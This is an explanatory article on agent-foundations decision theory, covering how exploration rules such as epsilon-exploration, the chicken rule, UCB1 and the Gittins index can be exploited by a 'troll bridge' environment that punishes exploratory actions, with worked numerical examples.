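# Exploration rules as a weakness: how decision agents can be led to avoid good actions

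## Why a decision agent needs a rule for trying actions

An exploration rule makes a decision agent take actions it does not currently rate best, so that it can learn what those actions lead to. Under the simplest such rule, epsilon-exploration, the agent ignores its own ranking and acts at random with a small fixed probability, written ε. But if the environment can detect when the rule is operating, it can make an action turn out badly only then, and the agent may come to avoid an action that would have served it well. Writers on the subject call such an environment a troll, after a thought experiment about a troll who blows up a bridge under anyone who crosses it for a bad reason. The problem arose in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

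### Estimates that nothing corrects

An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly can estimate the payoff of each action, take the action with the highest estimate, and revise that estimate after observing the payoff. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. Suppose one action always pays 0.5, another always pays 1, and the agent's initial estimates are 0.5 and 0 respectively. The agent takes the first action and receives 0.5, which matches its estimate. The second estimate stays at 0, so the agent takes the first action in every later round too. A better method of learning from payoffs would not help, because the agent never observes the second action's payoff.

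Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the general pattern: a mistaken belief marks an action as poor, the agent therefore avoids it, and the avoidance may remove the feedback that would have corrected the belief. They are concerned with agents that can reason about their own programs, and for these the trouble goes deeper than missing data. A common way to score an action is by its conditional expectation, the payoff the agent expects given the information that it takes the action. This rests on conditional probabilities of the form

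P(U = u | A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a),

where A is the action and U the payoff. When the agent is certain that it will not take a, the fraction is 0/0 and has no value. Certainty of this sort is hard to avoid: as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out, a sufficiently accurate description of the world gives probability zero to any action that the agent will not in fact take. What the agent wants is a counterfactual, a view of what would happen if it took the action. The conditional expectation is a stand-in for that, and it is least dependable for the actions the agent is least likely to take.

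### The 5-and-10 problem

The standard test case is a very easy decision. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The wiki entry *5-and-10* informally describes how the agent can still choose wrongly. The agent supposes that it will take the $5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, infers that $5 must be the larger sum, and takes it.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the puzzle in a form that lets one follow the error from round to round. His agent gets its expectations from a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical and empirical statements by running a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on them. An agent that reasons about its own code needs such a method because "this program outputs 5" is a mathematical fact, and ordinary probability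 theory leaves no room for doubt about mathematical facts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and the laws of probability require a conclusion to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

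In the market, each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price each day is the sentence's probability that day. A separate process proves theorems over time. Each day, traders with limited computing time see the prices and place orders. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without bound while its possible losses do not. A logical inductor is a market that no trader with limited computing time can exploit. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives the example of a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day makes 50 cents a day once the theorem is proved, so this market is not a logical inductor. The paper also proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one that limits simulated traders' budgets and sets prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing.

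The agent also needs to know what utility to expect if it takes the 10, and the traders use conditional bets for this. A conditional bet is void if its condition turns out false, so nobody wins or loses money. Traders can build one from ordinary shares. For a claim φ and a condition ψ, let q = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ). A trader who buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells q shares of ψ spends nothing on balance. If ψ is false, all of these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, the trader gains 1 − q when φ holds and loses q when it fails. The conditional probability q is therefore the price of a bet on φ conditional on ψ.

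In Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the agent faces the choice once in every round n. Its utility is the sum it takes divided by 10, so taking 5 yields 0.5 and taking 10 yields 1. Its program is one comparison:

Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and Aₙ = 10 otherwise,

where Eₙ is the market's expectation in round n. One would hope that the agent settles on 10 as the market gains experience. Garrabrant showed that there is a logical inductor with which it settles on 5.

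Suppose a single trader starts with most of the wealth in the market. It spends this wealth on conditional bets that hold the expected utility of taking 5 at about 0.5 and the expected utility of taking 10 at about 0, so the agent takes 5. The agent's utility is 0.5, so the bets about taking 5 were accurate and cost the trader nothing. The bets about taking 10 were as wrong as they could be, but they are void because the agent did not take 10. The trader still has all its money and does the same in the next round.

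Other traders cannot put this right. A rival that knows the true value of taking 10 can buy at a price near 0 a claim that would be worth 1, but the rival's bet is void too. It earns nothing and never grows rich enough to move the price. The market meets the no-exploitation standard throughout, since nobody can make money out of an error about an event that never happens. (Garrabrant assumes that the results of each round are in before the next one begins. If they arrive late, the trader can play the same trick on a sparser series of rounds.)

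The result shows that some logical inductors fail in this way, but not that a typical one would. In the comments on the post, William_S asked whether the rich trader was representative of the difficulty. Sam Eisenstat, a researcher who worked on these problems, replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to consider the worst case. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, though he called that a difficult question. He also noted that ideas from proof-based reasoning can repair this case, because the agent can prove what each action yields. The example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent cannot prove this and must generalise from experience.

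William_S also suggested a remedy, which was to give traders who bet on every action enough wealth that the market always rates each action at least ε likely. Eisenstat did not see how that would work. The bad trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10. If the agent never does, the trader's bets are void, however likely the market rates that action.

### Agents that search for proofs

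Agents that use proofs instead of probabilities can have the same problem. Such an agent searches for proofs of statements like "if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 10" and takes the action with the best proved result. In standard logic, a false statement implies every statement, so if the agent can prove that it will not take the $10, it can also prove that taking it would yield nothing, a fortune, or any other result. Such proofs, which researchers call spurious, are logically valid but useless for choosing an action. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing this danger for updateless decision theory (UDT), whose early formal versions chose actions by proof search.

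The agent does not need an independent reason to think that it will leave the $10 alone. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that looks for a proof that taking the $5 gives utility x and taking the $10 gives utility y. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5; if its search ends without one, it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, the utility is 5, and if the agent takes the $10, the utility is 0". If P has a proof, then with enough time the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because taking the $5 yields 5, and the second half is true because its condition, that the agent takes the $10, is false. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own logic can verify this argument. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, is that a system which can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.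 The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5, and more time to think does not help it.

The two authors admit that this agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it finds none. An agent that accepts any proof about its options, and tries short proofs first, will take the $10 in a world this simple, because the genuine proofs are very short. But spurious proofs are also short, and as the world becomes harder to predict, they hardly lengthen while genuine proofs do. If the world is replaced with one that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the agent finds a spurious proof first.

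No real agent is ever certain of its own behaviour, if only because hardware fails, so the conditional expectation is well defined. It can still be a poor guide to action. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent nearly always takes the left-hand path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it should expect to be insane, with all the harm that follows, so it goes left. This expectation reasonably describes what is likely to be true when the agent goes right, but it has no bearing on where the right-hand path leads. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a version in which the action that requires the cosmic ray is the best one available, and an agent told that it is about to take this action would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

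According to *Musings on Exploration*, a post on the value of exploration steps, an error in the underlying estimates grows in inverse proportion to the action's probability, because the conditional expectation divides by that probability. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.002 for an action that the agent takes half the time. For an action with probability 0.001, it becomes 1, which is the whole range of possible utilities in Garrabrant's problem.

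### From the chicken rule to random exploration

All these agents would be cured by taking the neglected action now and then, or at least by being unable to rule it out. In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Abram Demski lists four rules to that effect and connects them in a chain:

1. If the agent proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action.
2. If the agent gives an action probability zero, it takes that action.
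3. If the agent gives an action a probability below ε, it takes that action.
4. With probability ε, the agent takes an action at random.

The first two are forms of the chicken rule. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* contains an early statement of it, in which the agent begins by playing "chicken with the universe"; according to the post, the basic idea came from Vladimir Nesov and the post's author. If the agent could prove that it would not take the $10, the rule would make it take the $10, and its logic would have proved something false. Sound logic cannot do this, so no such proof exists, the rule is never triggered, and the agent cannot use such a proof to derive nonsense about the $10. The drawback is that the agent deliberately keeps itself from knowing its next move.

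Using probability zero as the condition extends the idea to agents that compute expectations, and it removes the undefined 0/0. The first two rules are identical for an agent that assigns probability zero to everything it can refute and a positive probability to everything else. Raising the threshold from zero to ε addresses the worry about small probabilities. An agent has little experience of actions it almost never takes, so Demski treats a tiny probability like an undefined case.

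Garrabrant's repair for the 5-and-10 agent is the third rule. Before comparing expectations, the agent checks whether the market gives either action a probability below ε, and if so takes that action. This makes the agent explore at irregular times without a coin toss. While the rich trader keeps the agent's ranking fixed on 5, the agent takes 10 exactly when the price of "the agent takes 10" is below ε. That sentence resembles the liar paradox, since it is true only if its price is low. *Logical Induction* proves that the prices of such sentences converge to the threshold, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side the next one will fall on, and that the share of the sentences that come true keeps returning to the threshold value. The agent thus takes 10 on roughly a fraction ε of rounds, at times the market cannot predict. Each time, the bets about taking 10 finally count,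 and the trader that priced a utility of 1 at nearly 0 loses money. Garrabrant concludes that the agent converges to taking 10, except for a proportion ε of the time.

Epsilon-exploration, the fourth rule, replaces the agent's own probabilities with an outside source of randomness. Demski sees the same purpose at both ends of the chain. The chicken rule secures, for every action, a logically possible world in which the agent takes it, so that reasoning about the action makes sense. Epsilon-exploration secures actual experience of every action, so that estimates have something to rest on. The likeness has limits. A sound agent with a chicken rule pays nothing for it in practice, since the rule stays idle, while an agent that explores really does take actions it thinks are bad, and Garrabrant warns that for an agent with many decisions to make this could be disastrous. The chicken rule may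 also be dispensable in a way that exploration is not: a commenter on his post, cousin_it, observed that agents with an oracle for what is provable can manage without it. (Demski's own case against the chicken rule is another application of Löb's theorem, and whether exploration may fade away over time is the subject of *a difficulty with density zero exploration*.)

### Two causes of one action

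Exploration helps only if the agent cannot predict it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that if the agent could tell it was not about to explore, it could treat the ordinary rounds as a separate case and apply nothing it learned from exploring. The post *Predictable Exploration* adds that an agent which foresees its exploratory choice knows what it is about to do, and its expectations about every other action become unreliable again. But unpredictable exploration has a drawback too, according to the same post. The agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when everyone expects the action.

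Under each rule on Demski's list, an agent may thus take an action deliberately, because it rates that action best, or as exploration, because a proof, a probability below ε, or a random draw triggered the rule. Garrabrant points out that deliberate and exploratory actions can differ in how long the agent computes before acting and, more seriously, in how predictable the action is.

A small change to his example shows how this can hurt the agent. Let the utility be (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000, so that the agent gains a little by taking 10 and a great deal if the market expects it to take 5. An agent that reliably takes 5 earns about 0.105. When it explores by taking 10, the market still expects 5, so the agent keeps the large reward and earns about 0.110. It learns that 10 is better and switches, but the market then comes to expect 10, and the agent ends up with about 0.010 a round. Exploration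 correctly showed the agent what it earns by taking 10 unexpectedly, but this misled it about what it would earn by taking 10 regularly. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. Stealing may benefit the applicant as a rare exploratory act that the interviewer cannot predict or does not think worth punishing, but an applicant who would steal regularly won't get the job.

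In both cases, the payoffs depend on what others can predict, and nothing in the environment is trying to mislead the agent. But an environment could also make the payoff depend directly on whether the agent chose the action or its exploration rule triggered it. In a comment, the *Musings on Exploration* author attributes the troll's power over the traveller at the bridge to the "two distinct causes" of an attempt to cross. The agent records both kinds of crossing as the same action, because otherwise exploring would teach it nothing. However, an environment that can read the agent's code, observe its random draws or compute its probabilities can tell them apart.

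## How punishing exploration teaches an agent to avoid a good action

An agent can be misled in this way just by averaging its past rewards, even if it doesn't reason about its own code. *Musings on Exploration* describes a bridge with a troll beneath it. Crossing deliberately is the better action, since it earns the agent 1, while staying on its own side earns 0.5. But if the agent crosses because its exploration rule fired, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

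### The bridge in numbers

Suppose an agent comes to the bridge once a round and estimates the payoffs of staying and crossing. Each estimate is the average payoff it has received from that action, or an initial guess if it has not received any. Its initial guess for staying is 0.5, which is correct. On 90% of rounds, the agent takes the action with the higher estimate. On the other 10%, it explores by tossing a fair coin to choose an action, so exploratory crossings make up 5% of all rounds.

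| Kind of round | Share of rounds | Payoff if the agent rates staying higher | Payoff if the agent rates crossing higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 90% | 0.5 (stays) | 1 (crosses) |
| Exploration, coin picks staying | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploration, coin picks crossing | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Average per round | | 0.475 | 0.925 |

Suppose the agent initially estimates the value of crossing at 0.4. Because this is below 0.5, it never crosses deliberately. It crosses only when the coin flip requires it, and it receives a reward of 0 each time. After 1,000 rounds it has crossed about fifty times, which looks like overwhelming evidence against crossing. In an ordinary bandit problem, fifty trials would have corrected an estimate that was too low. Here they make the error larger, because the estimate drops from 0.4 to 0 while the true value of a deliberate crossing is 1.

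The agent keeps earning 0.475 a round indefinitely. It would have earned 0.5 a round if it had never explored, so exploration reduces its earnings by 0.025 a round and gives it misleading information.

If the initial estimate is instead 0.8, the agent crosses on every round in which it does not explore. In 100 rounds it crosses about 95 times, 90 of them deliberately, so its crossings average 90/95, or about 0.95. That is well above 0.5, so the agent keeps crossing and earns 0.925 a round. The two agents differ only in their initial estimate, yet one earns almost twice as much as the other. Abram Demski likewise observes in *Troll Bridge* that a simple learner may never learn to cross, but that if its expectation before seeing any evidence is high enough, it crosses from the start and keeps crossing.

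### How firmly the agent holds its first estimate

An agent that starts with a high estimate of crossing can still learn to avoid it. In the agent above, the first payoff from crossing completely replaces the starting estimate. The first crossing has a 5.3% chance (0.05/0.95) of being exploratory. If it is, the estimate becomes 0 and the agent stops crossing deliberately, which puts it in the same position as the agent that started at 0.4.

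Bad luck can also strike a little later. Since crossings pay either 1 or 0, their average falls below 0.5 once exploratory crossings outnumber deliberate ones. Of the crossings this agent makes while it still favours the bridge, 18 in 19 are deliberate and 1 in 19 is exploratory. By the standard formula for a gambler's chance of ruin, the probability that the exploratory ones ever get ahead is (1/19)/(18/19) = 1/18, or 5.6%. Nearly all of the danger lies in the very first crossing. (This assumes that the agent crosses when its two estimates are exactly equal. If it stays in that case, a single exploratory crossing straight after a single deliberate one is enough to stop it, and the probability rises to 2/19, or 10.5%.)

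The agent can protect itself by treating its first estimate as though it rested on several observations. If the estimate starts at 1 and has the weight of k earlier crossings, the agent gives up only once exploratory crossings outnumber deliberate ones by k + 1. This has probability (1/18)^(k+1), which is 0.3% for k = 1 and under 0.02% for k = 2. If the estimate starts below 0.5, the extra weight only slows its fall towards 0.

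Exploring more makes this problem worse, even though it is the usual way to correct a wrong estimate. For an agent with a high but weakly held estimate, the chance of giving up on the bridge is about 0.5% if it explores on 1% of rounds, and 12.5% if it explores on 20%. If it explores on more than two thirds of rounds, its crossings average less than 0.5 even while it crosses on every round when it is not exploring.

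Many learning algorithms give recent payoffs more weight than old ones to keep up with a changing world. If each new payoff moves such an agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards that payoff, seven exploratory crossings in a row will lower the estimate from 1 to 0.48. The chance that any particular seven crossings are all exploratory is about 1 in 900 million. But the agent cannot recover from such a run, so over an unlimited number of rounds it is certain to end up on the near side of the bridge.

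### What the failure depends on

The troll must be able to detect why the agent crossed. If it blew up the bridge on a random 5% of rounds, whatever the agent's reasons, crossing would average 0.95 for every agent, and agents would learn this by exploring. The penalty must also be large enough. If an exploratory crossing gave a reward of 0.6 instead of 0, even the agent that started at 0.4 would learn to cross, and would then discover that crossing deliberately gives a higher reward.

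The agent must also start with a low or easily overturned estimate of the payoff from crossing, and it must see only the payoffs of actions it takes. An agent that could watch other travellers cross deliberately and safely would have a reason to raise its estimate. One commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggested that agents built on logical inductors learn mostly from exploration by similar but simpler agents, rather than from their own. That would not help if the troll treated the simpler agents the same way, because their exploratory crossings would fail too.

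*Musings on Exploration* concludes that the bridge is probably an unfair environment, in which an agent should not be required to do well, because randomised trials are among the best tools for finding out what an action causes and the troll specifically attacks them. Demski also finds nothing wrong with how the simple learner reacts. He considers a harsher troll, which punishes any crossing that a record of successful crossings does not justify. A high starting estimate is then useless, since the agent needs a record of successful crossings before it can make its first one. But Demski regards this as merely tormenting the learner, since anyone who got burned every time would stop putting a hand in the fire. He is more troubled by agents that can reason about their own code, which may refuse to cross whatever their prior.

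Both authors are judging whether the example discredits exploration as a design, and the objection that the example is unfair has some merit there. But the agent earns the same amount whether or not the example is fair.

### Recording why the agent crossed

An obvious fix is for the agent to record why it made each crossing and average deliberate and exploratory crossings separately. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) develop a similar method in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, for a problem that is nearly the reverse of the bridge. A crooked casino has pairs of slot machines, one of which may be blinking. Which machine a gambler prefers depends on whether the gambler is drunk and which machine is blinking, though gamblers do not know this. The machines can sense both conditions, and the one the gambler is inclined to play pays out less often. Ordinary customers therefore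 win 15% of the time. Government inspectors, who assign gamblers to machines at random, find a win rate of 30%, exactly the legal minimum.

In the casino, gamblers' ordinary choices do worse than random ones. Standard bandit algorithms, including epsilon-exploration, do no better there than tossing a coin, because both machines pay 30% on average. To learn a better strategy, the gambler can note which machine they were about to choose just before playing, then pick one at random. Sorting the results by both the intended and the actual choice shows that playing the intended machine wins 15% of the time and playing the other one wins 45%. A gambler who has learned this can triple their winnings by always going against their first inclination.

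It should be easy to record whether a program's exploration rule fired, whereas a human gambler may struggle to observe an intention. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that a program's interface defines its possible inputs, and so the possible causes of what it does. A learning algorithm with access to the program can therefore probably determine why the program acted as it did.

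At the bridge, keeping separate records for exploratory and deliberate crossings eliminates the 5.6% risk for an agent that starts with a high but weakly held estimate. If its first crossing is exploratory and yields a reward of 0, that reward goes into the exploratory average. Its estimate for deliberate crossing stays at 0.8, so it crosses at the next opportunity, receives 1, and has no further trouble.

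The agent that starts at 0.4 gains much less. It no longer wrongly concludes that deliberate crossings are worth 0, but it learns nothing else about them, so its estimate never moves from 0.4. The casino method relies on gamblers intending to play each machine about half the time, which provides data for every combination of intention and action. For each combination, Bareinboim and colleagues divide the total payoff by the number of times it has occurred. If an agent never crosses deliberately, the result for deliberate crossings is 0/0, the same undefined fraction that arises when an agent is certain of its own action.

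Keeping separate records also causes a problem where there is no troll. On an ordinary bridge, the agent that starts at 0.4 would get 1 from each of its fifty exploratory crossings, record them as exploration, and still refuse to cross. This is why Demski and Garrabrant want the agent to be unable to treat exploration as a special case. A compromise would be to combine the two averages until the evidence shows that they differ, but the agent has no deliberate crossings to compare with the exploratory ones. It could decide to cross a few times to get that evidence, but crossing in order to learn is also exploration. Whether an environment can detect and punish that depends on the exploration method.

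### Exploration that misleads without a troll

A learner can also go wrong without a troll, as in Garrabrant's variant of the 5-and-10 problem, where the agent gains a little by taking 10 and far more if the market expects it to take 5. Its payoffs in the four possible cases are:

| | Market expects 5 | Market expects 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes 5 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Agent takes 10 | 0.110 | 0.010 |

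Within each column, taking 10 is better by 0.005. Moving from the right-hand column to the left adds 0.1, twenty times as much. An exploring agent only compares entries within a column, because the market cannot predict an exploratory choice. It therefore ends up at the bottom right of the table, with 0.010 instead of 0.105.

At the bridge, an agent with a firm, high estimate can keep crossing almost indefinitely, but in Garrabrant's problem even an agent that starts by taking 5 switches to 10. Exploring 5 then yields only 0.005, so the agent has no reason to switch back. Keeping separate records would not obviously help. After the switch, the agent has plenty of experience of taking 10 deliberately and correctly values it at about 0.01. But it has no experience of taking 5 when the market predicts that it will, unless it remembers how much it used to earn.

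The two problems also differ in that the troll does harm because it can detect exploration, while Garrabrant's agent does badly because the market cannot. Garrabrant notes that a much more powerful predictor that could foresee exploration would reward exploring 5 and punish exploring 10. The agent would then compare 0.105 with 0.010 and learn the right lesson from exploring. Hiding exploration from the environment would therefore defeat the troll but would not protect an agent in Garrabrant's problem.

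He describes the same process in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent plays against an opponent of similar ability that tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. Suppose they start out cooperating. When the agent defects at random, the opponent has not predicted it and still cooperates, so the agent does better than it would have by cooperating. The agent learns to defect, the opponent gradually learns to expect this, and cooperation collapses. The agent never connects the collapse with its own choices, because on each occasion the opponent's prediction was independent of the agent's move.

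*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more everyday example. The maker of a self-driving car might compare careful and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably comes out ahead. But once a whole fleet drives carefully and everyone knows it, people may start cutting in front of the cars and refusing to give way. Journeys then take longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit is lost. The paper cites reports that human drivers bully timid automated cars.

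### What value-based learners can settle on

Bell and colleagues study the general case in which payoffs depend on both the action an agent takes and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Their results concern value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and increasingly favour the one with the highest estimate. The bridge agent is a simple learner of this type, except that its exploration never fades.

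Their main theorem is that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is a best action given that the agent is following that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner comes to take its top-rated action almost always, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. For common learning methods, the second condition holds if the agent tries every action infinitely often, its learning rates are suitable, and payoffs vary continuously with the policy. The result holds because if some other action were better under the current policy, the agent would eventually discover this by exploring and would move away from that policy.

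Being ratifiable does not make a policy good, as their version of Newcomb's problem shows. In this classic puzzle, an agent may take one closed box or take it together with a second box whose contents it can see. A predictor has already filled the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the second box alone. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. In the paper's payoffs, taking one box is worth 10p on average and taking both is worth 5 + 10p. Taking both is always better by 5, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time. But the average payoff of the whole policy is

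p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when p = 1. The best policy earns 10 and the only one on which the learner can settle earns 5.

Suppose the payoff for crossing the bridge depended on the agent's policy and equaled the probability that the agent crosses. The theorem would then allow the agent to settle on either crossing or staying. An agent that never crosses except to explore would get almost nothing from crossing, so staying is ratifiable. An agent that always crosses would get 1, which is more than the 0.5 for staying, so crossing is ratifiable too. The learner can therefore reach the good policy, but as in the troll's version, whether it does can depend on its starting estimates. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, continued exploration rules out the good policy.

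A second theorem covers learners that need not try every action infinitely often. It sets a weaker condition, which is that all the actions the learner continues to take with positive probability must be equally good under its policy. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always taking one box. An agent that stops exploring could therefore stay with the best policy in Newcomb's problem, though it is not guaranteed to find it. It could also stay with a terrible policy in an ordinary bandit problem.

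Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will probably choose and waits there. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. An agent that almost always takes its top-rated action cannot do that, so its policy never converges. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which learners that come near the only ratifiable policy are driven away from it. They proved that a broad class of learners almost surely fails to converge in this problem, including some that choose actions with smoothly varying probabilities. In simulations of a lopsided Death in Damascus, however, learners that choose this way reliably found the best policy as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

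The share of rounds in which the learner takes each action may settle even when the policy keeps changing. For problems with a single repeated choice, the paper gives conditions under which a learner can keep exploring an action while that action's share of rounds shrinks to zero. If the agent explores while mostly taking its usual actions, the explored action only has to look no better than the usual ones at those times for this to happen. It need not be a poor action for an agent that takes it regularly. The same thing happens to the pessimistic agent at the bridge, though here no troll is needed.

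The paper covers fairly simple learners and suggests that an agent might avoid these failures by predicting the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares policies this way, judging each by its worst case. In a Newcomb problem with boxes worth 1 and 10, the agent takes one box whenever the predictor is more than 55% accurate, which is the right threshold for those payoffs. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so the result does not show that it could have learned them by exploring.

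*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a theory of learning in which an agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a payoff. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects, and may keep rejecting it only if the promises prove false. Such agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and a pair of them can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where learners that minimise regret (the shortfall from what other actions would have paid) end up defecting. The proof for Newcomb's problem relies on a guarantee that if some identifiable action pays at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, the agent will come to earn at least that much on average. Crossing the troll's bridge pays 1 or 0 depending on why the agent crossed, so the agent is guaranteed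 only the 0.5 for staying.

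## Which exploration methods an environment can target

Epsilon-exploration is easy for a troll to target because the coin toss is a separate event that the troll can watch for. Many other exploration methods toss no coin, but *Musings on Exploration* argues that switching to one of them will rarely protect an agent. The post goes through Wikipedia's list of bandit algorithms, looks in each for something that marks an action as exploratory, and concludes that some version of the bridge plausibly defeats nearly any agent one could design. The post gives no numbers, but they are easy to supply for a million rounds at the same bridge, where the reward is 0.5 for staying, 1 for a deliberate crossing and 0 for an exploratory crossing.

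### Optimistic methods

An optimistic method scores each action by a deliberately generous estimate, and is more generous the less often the agent has tried the action. The best-known example is UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound"), from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The agent tries every action once. After that, in each round t, it takes the action with the highest value of

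average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / s),

where s is the number of times it has taken that action. The second term is an uncertainty bonus. It shrinks each time the agent takes the action and grows slowly while the agent does not, so the score of a neglected action creeps up until the agent tries it again.

The exploration trigger is a round in which staying has the higher average payoff, but the bonus gives crossing the higher score. The troll strikes in those rounds. It can identify them without looking inside the agent because UCB1 is deterministic. Anyone who knows the formula and has a record of the payoffs can predict every crossing and whether the bonus caused it.

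Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 0.4 for crossing, which it counts as one earlier crossing. Its first real crossing is exploratory and fails, and the average falls towards 0. After s failures, the score for crossing is roughly √(2 ln t / s). The agent crosses again only if this score is more than about 0.5, so only while s is less than 8 ln t. At the millionth round 8 ln t is 110.5, so the agent crosses about 110 times in a million rounds and fails every time.

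With a starting estimate of 0.8, crossing has the higher average from the outset, so every crossing is deliberate and earns a reward of 1. The agent still explores, but by choosing to stay in about 110 rounds, which the troll does not punish. UCB1 is safer here than epsilon-exploration, where exploratory crossings had a 5.6% chance of leading even an agent that favoured the bridge to avoid it.

UCB1 as published has no starting estimate, but it must try each action once. The outcome depends on whether the troll counts the first crossing as exploration. If it does, the agent gets 0 and ends up like the agent that started with an estimate of 0.4. If it doesn't, the agent gets 1 and keeps crossing.

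A better-tuned bonus helps the agent very little. Auer and colleagues also tested UCB1-Tuned, whose bonus is smaller and depends on how much an action's payoffs vary, and found it substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments. At the bridge, an agent using UCB1-Tuned would make about 14 failed crossings instead of 110. Over a million rounds, it would lose about 48 fewer units of payoff, but it would still miss the roughly half million units it could have gained by crossing deliberately.

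*Musings on Exploration* discusses an older optimistic method from Burnetas and Katehakis's *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (1997). The method covers problems in which an action also changes the situation the agent will face next, and it scores each action by an inflated estimate of its long-run value. Cowan, Katehakis and Pirutinsky (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simplified version, in which the agent scores each action by the most favourable outcome probabilities that its record has not yet made too implausible. At the bridge, the agent stops crossing once its failures make a success rate of 50% too implausible, which takes about log₂ t failures, or 20 in a million rounds (leaving aside a small correction that keeps the estimated probabilities above zero). This is because a bridge that worked half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance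 of failing 20 times in a row.

The post says this method also explores in a second way, by taking historically improbable actions at a roughly logarithmic rate. That seems to be a loose description. Tewari and Bartlett's *Optimistic Linear Programming gives Logarithmic Regret for Irreducible MDPs* presents an algorithm that is modelled on the 1997 one and does include a forced step. But the step applies only when all the actions that currently look best are about to fall below a minimum number of trials. The agent then takes one of those actions, so a troll looking for exploration to punish would find none in this step. The logarithmic rate comes from the inflated scores.

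Another method in Cowan and colleagues' paper fits the post's description better because it is deterministic and has an explicit exploration clause. It sets a quota for how often the agent should have tried each inferior-looking action by now, and if any action is below its quota, the agent takes the one furthest behind. For a bridge that has always failed, the quota is again about log₂ t. The troll needs only to know the quota and count the crossings, and the agent fails about 20 times.

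### Methods that put a price on information

Other methods add to an action's expected payoff an estimate of what its result would be worth later. The classic case is the Gittins index, which Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain with a puzzle about boxes. An agent has an open box worth 10 and may pay 1 to open another, which holds either 14 or nothing with equal probability. It can keep only one prize. The closed box holds 7 on average, which is less than 10, but opening it is still right because the agent can fall back on the 10:

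½ · 14 + ½ · 10 − 1 = 11.

The index of the closed box is the sure prize that would make the agent indifferent about opening it. Here the index is 12, because a half chance of gaining 2 is worth the fee of 1. The index of a sure prize is the prize itself, and the agent always takes the option with the highest index. This rule is optimal, given the agent's beliefs, in bandit problems where later payoffs count for less than earlier ones.

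Suppose the agent's evidence about crossing the bridge amounts to one success and one failure, so it expects 0.5 from crossing, the same as from staying. Each round counts for 75% as much as the one before. *Gittens Index* (2019), a short reference entry, reprints figures from the 1979 paper that introduced the index, and the index for this state is 0.6211. The agent crosses only because of the extra 0.1211, which is the value it places on information. If a troll strikes whenever this value exceeds 0.1, the agent gets 0. Its evidence is now one success and two failures, for which the index is 0.4256. This is below 0.5, so the agent stays, and since staying teaches it nothing about crossing, it never crosses again.

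If the agent had started with the equivalent of two successes and one failure, crossing would have had an expected reward of 0.667 and an index of 0.7465. The gap between them would have been 0.08, so the same troll would have let the agent cross. Each success narrows the gap further, so this agent would have earned 1 in every round.

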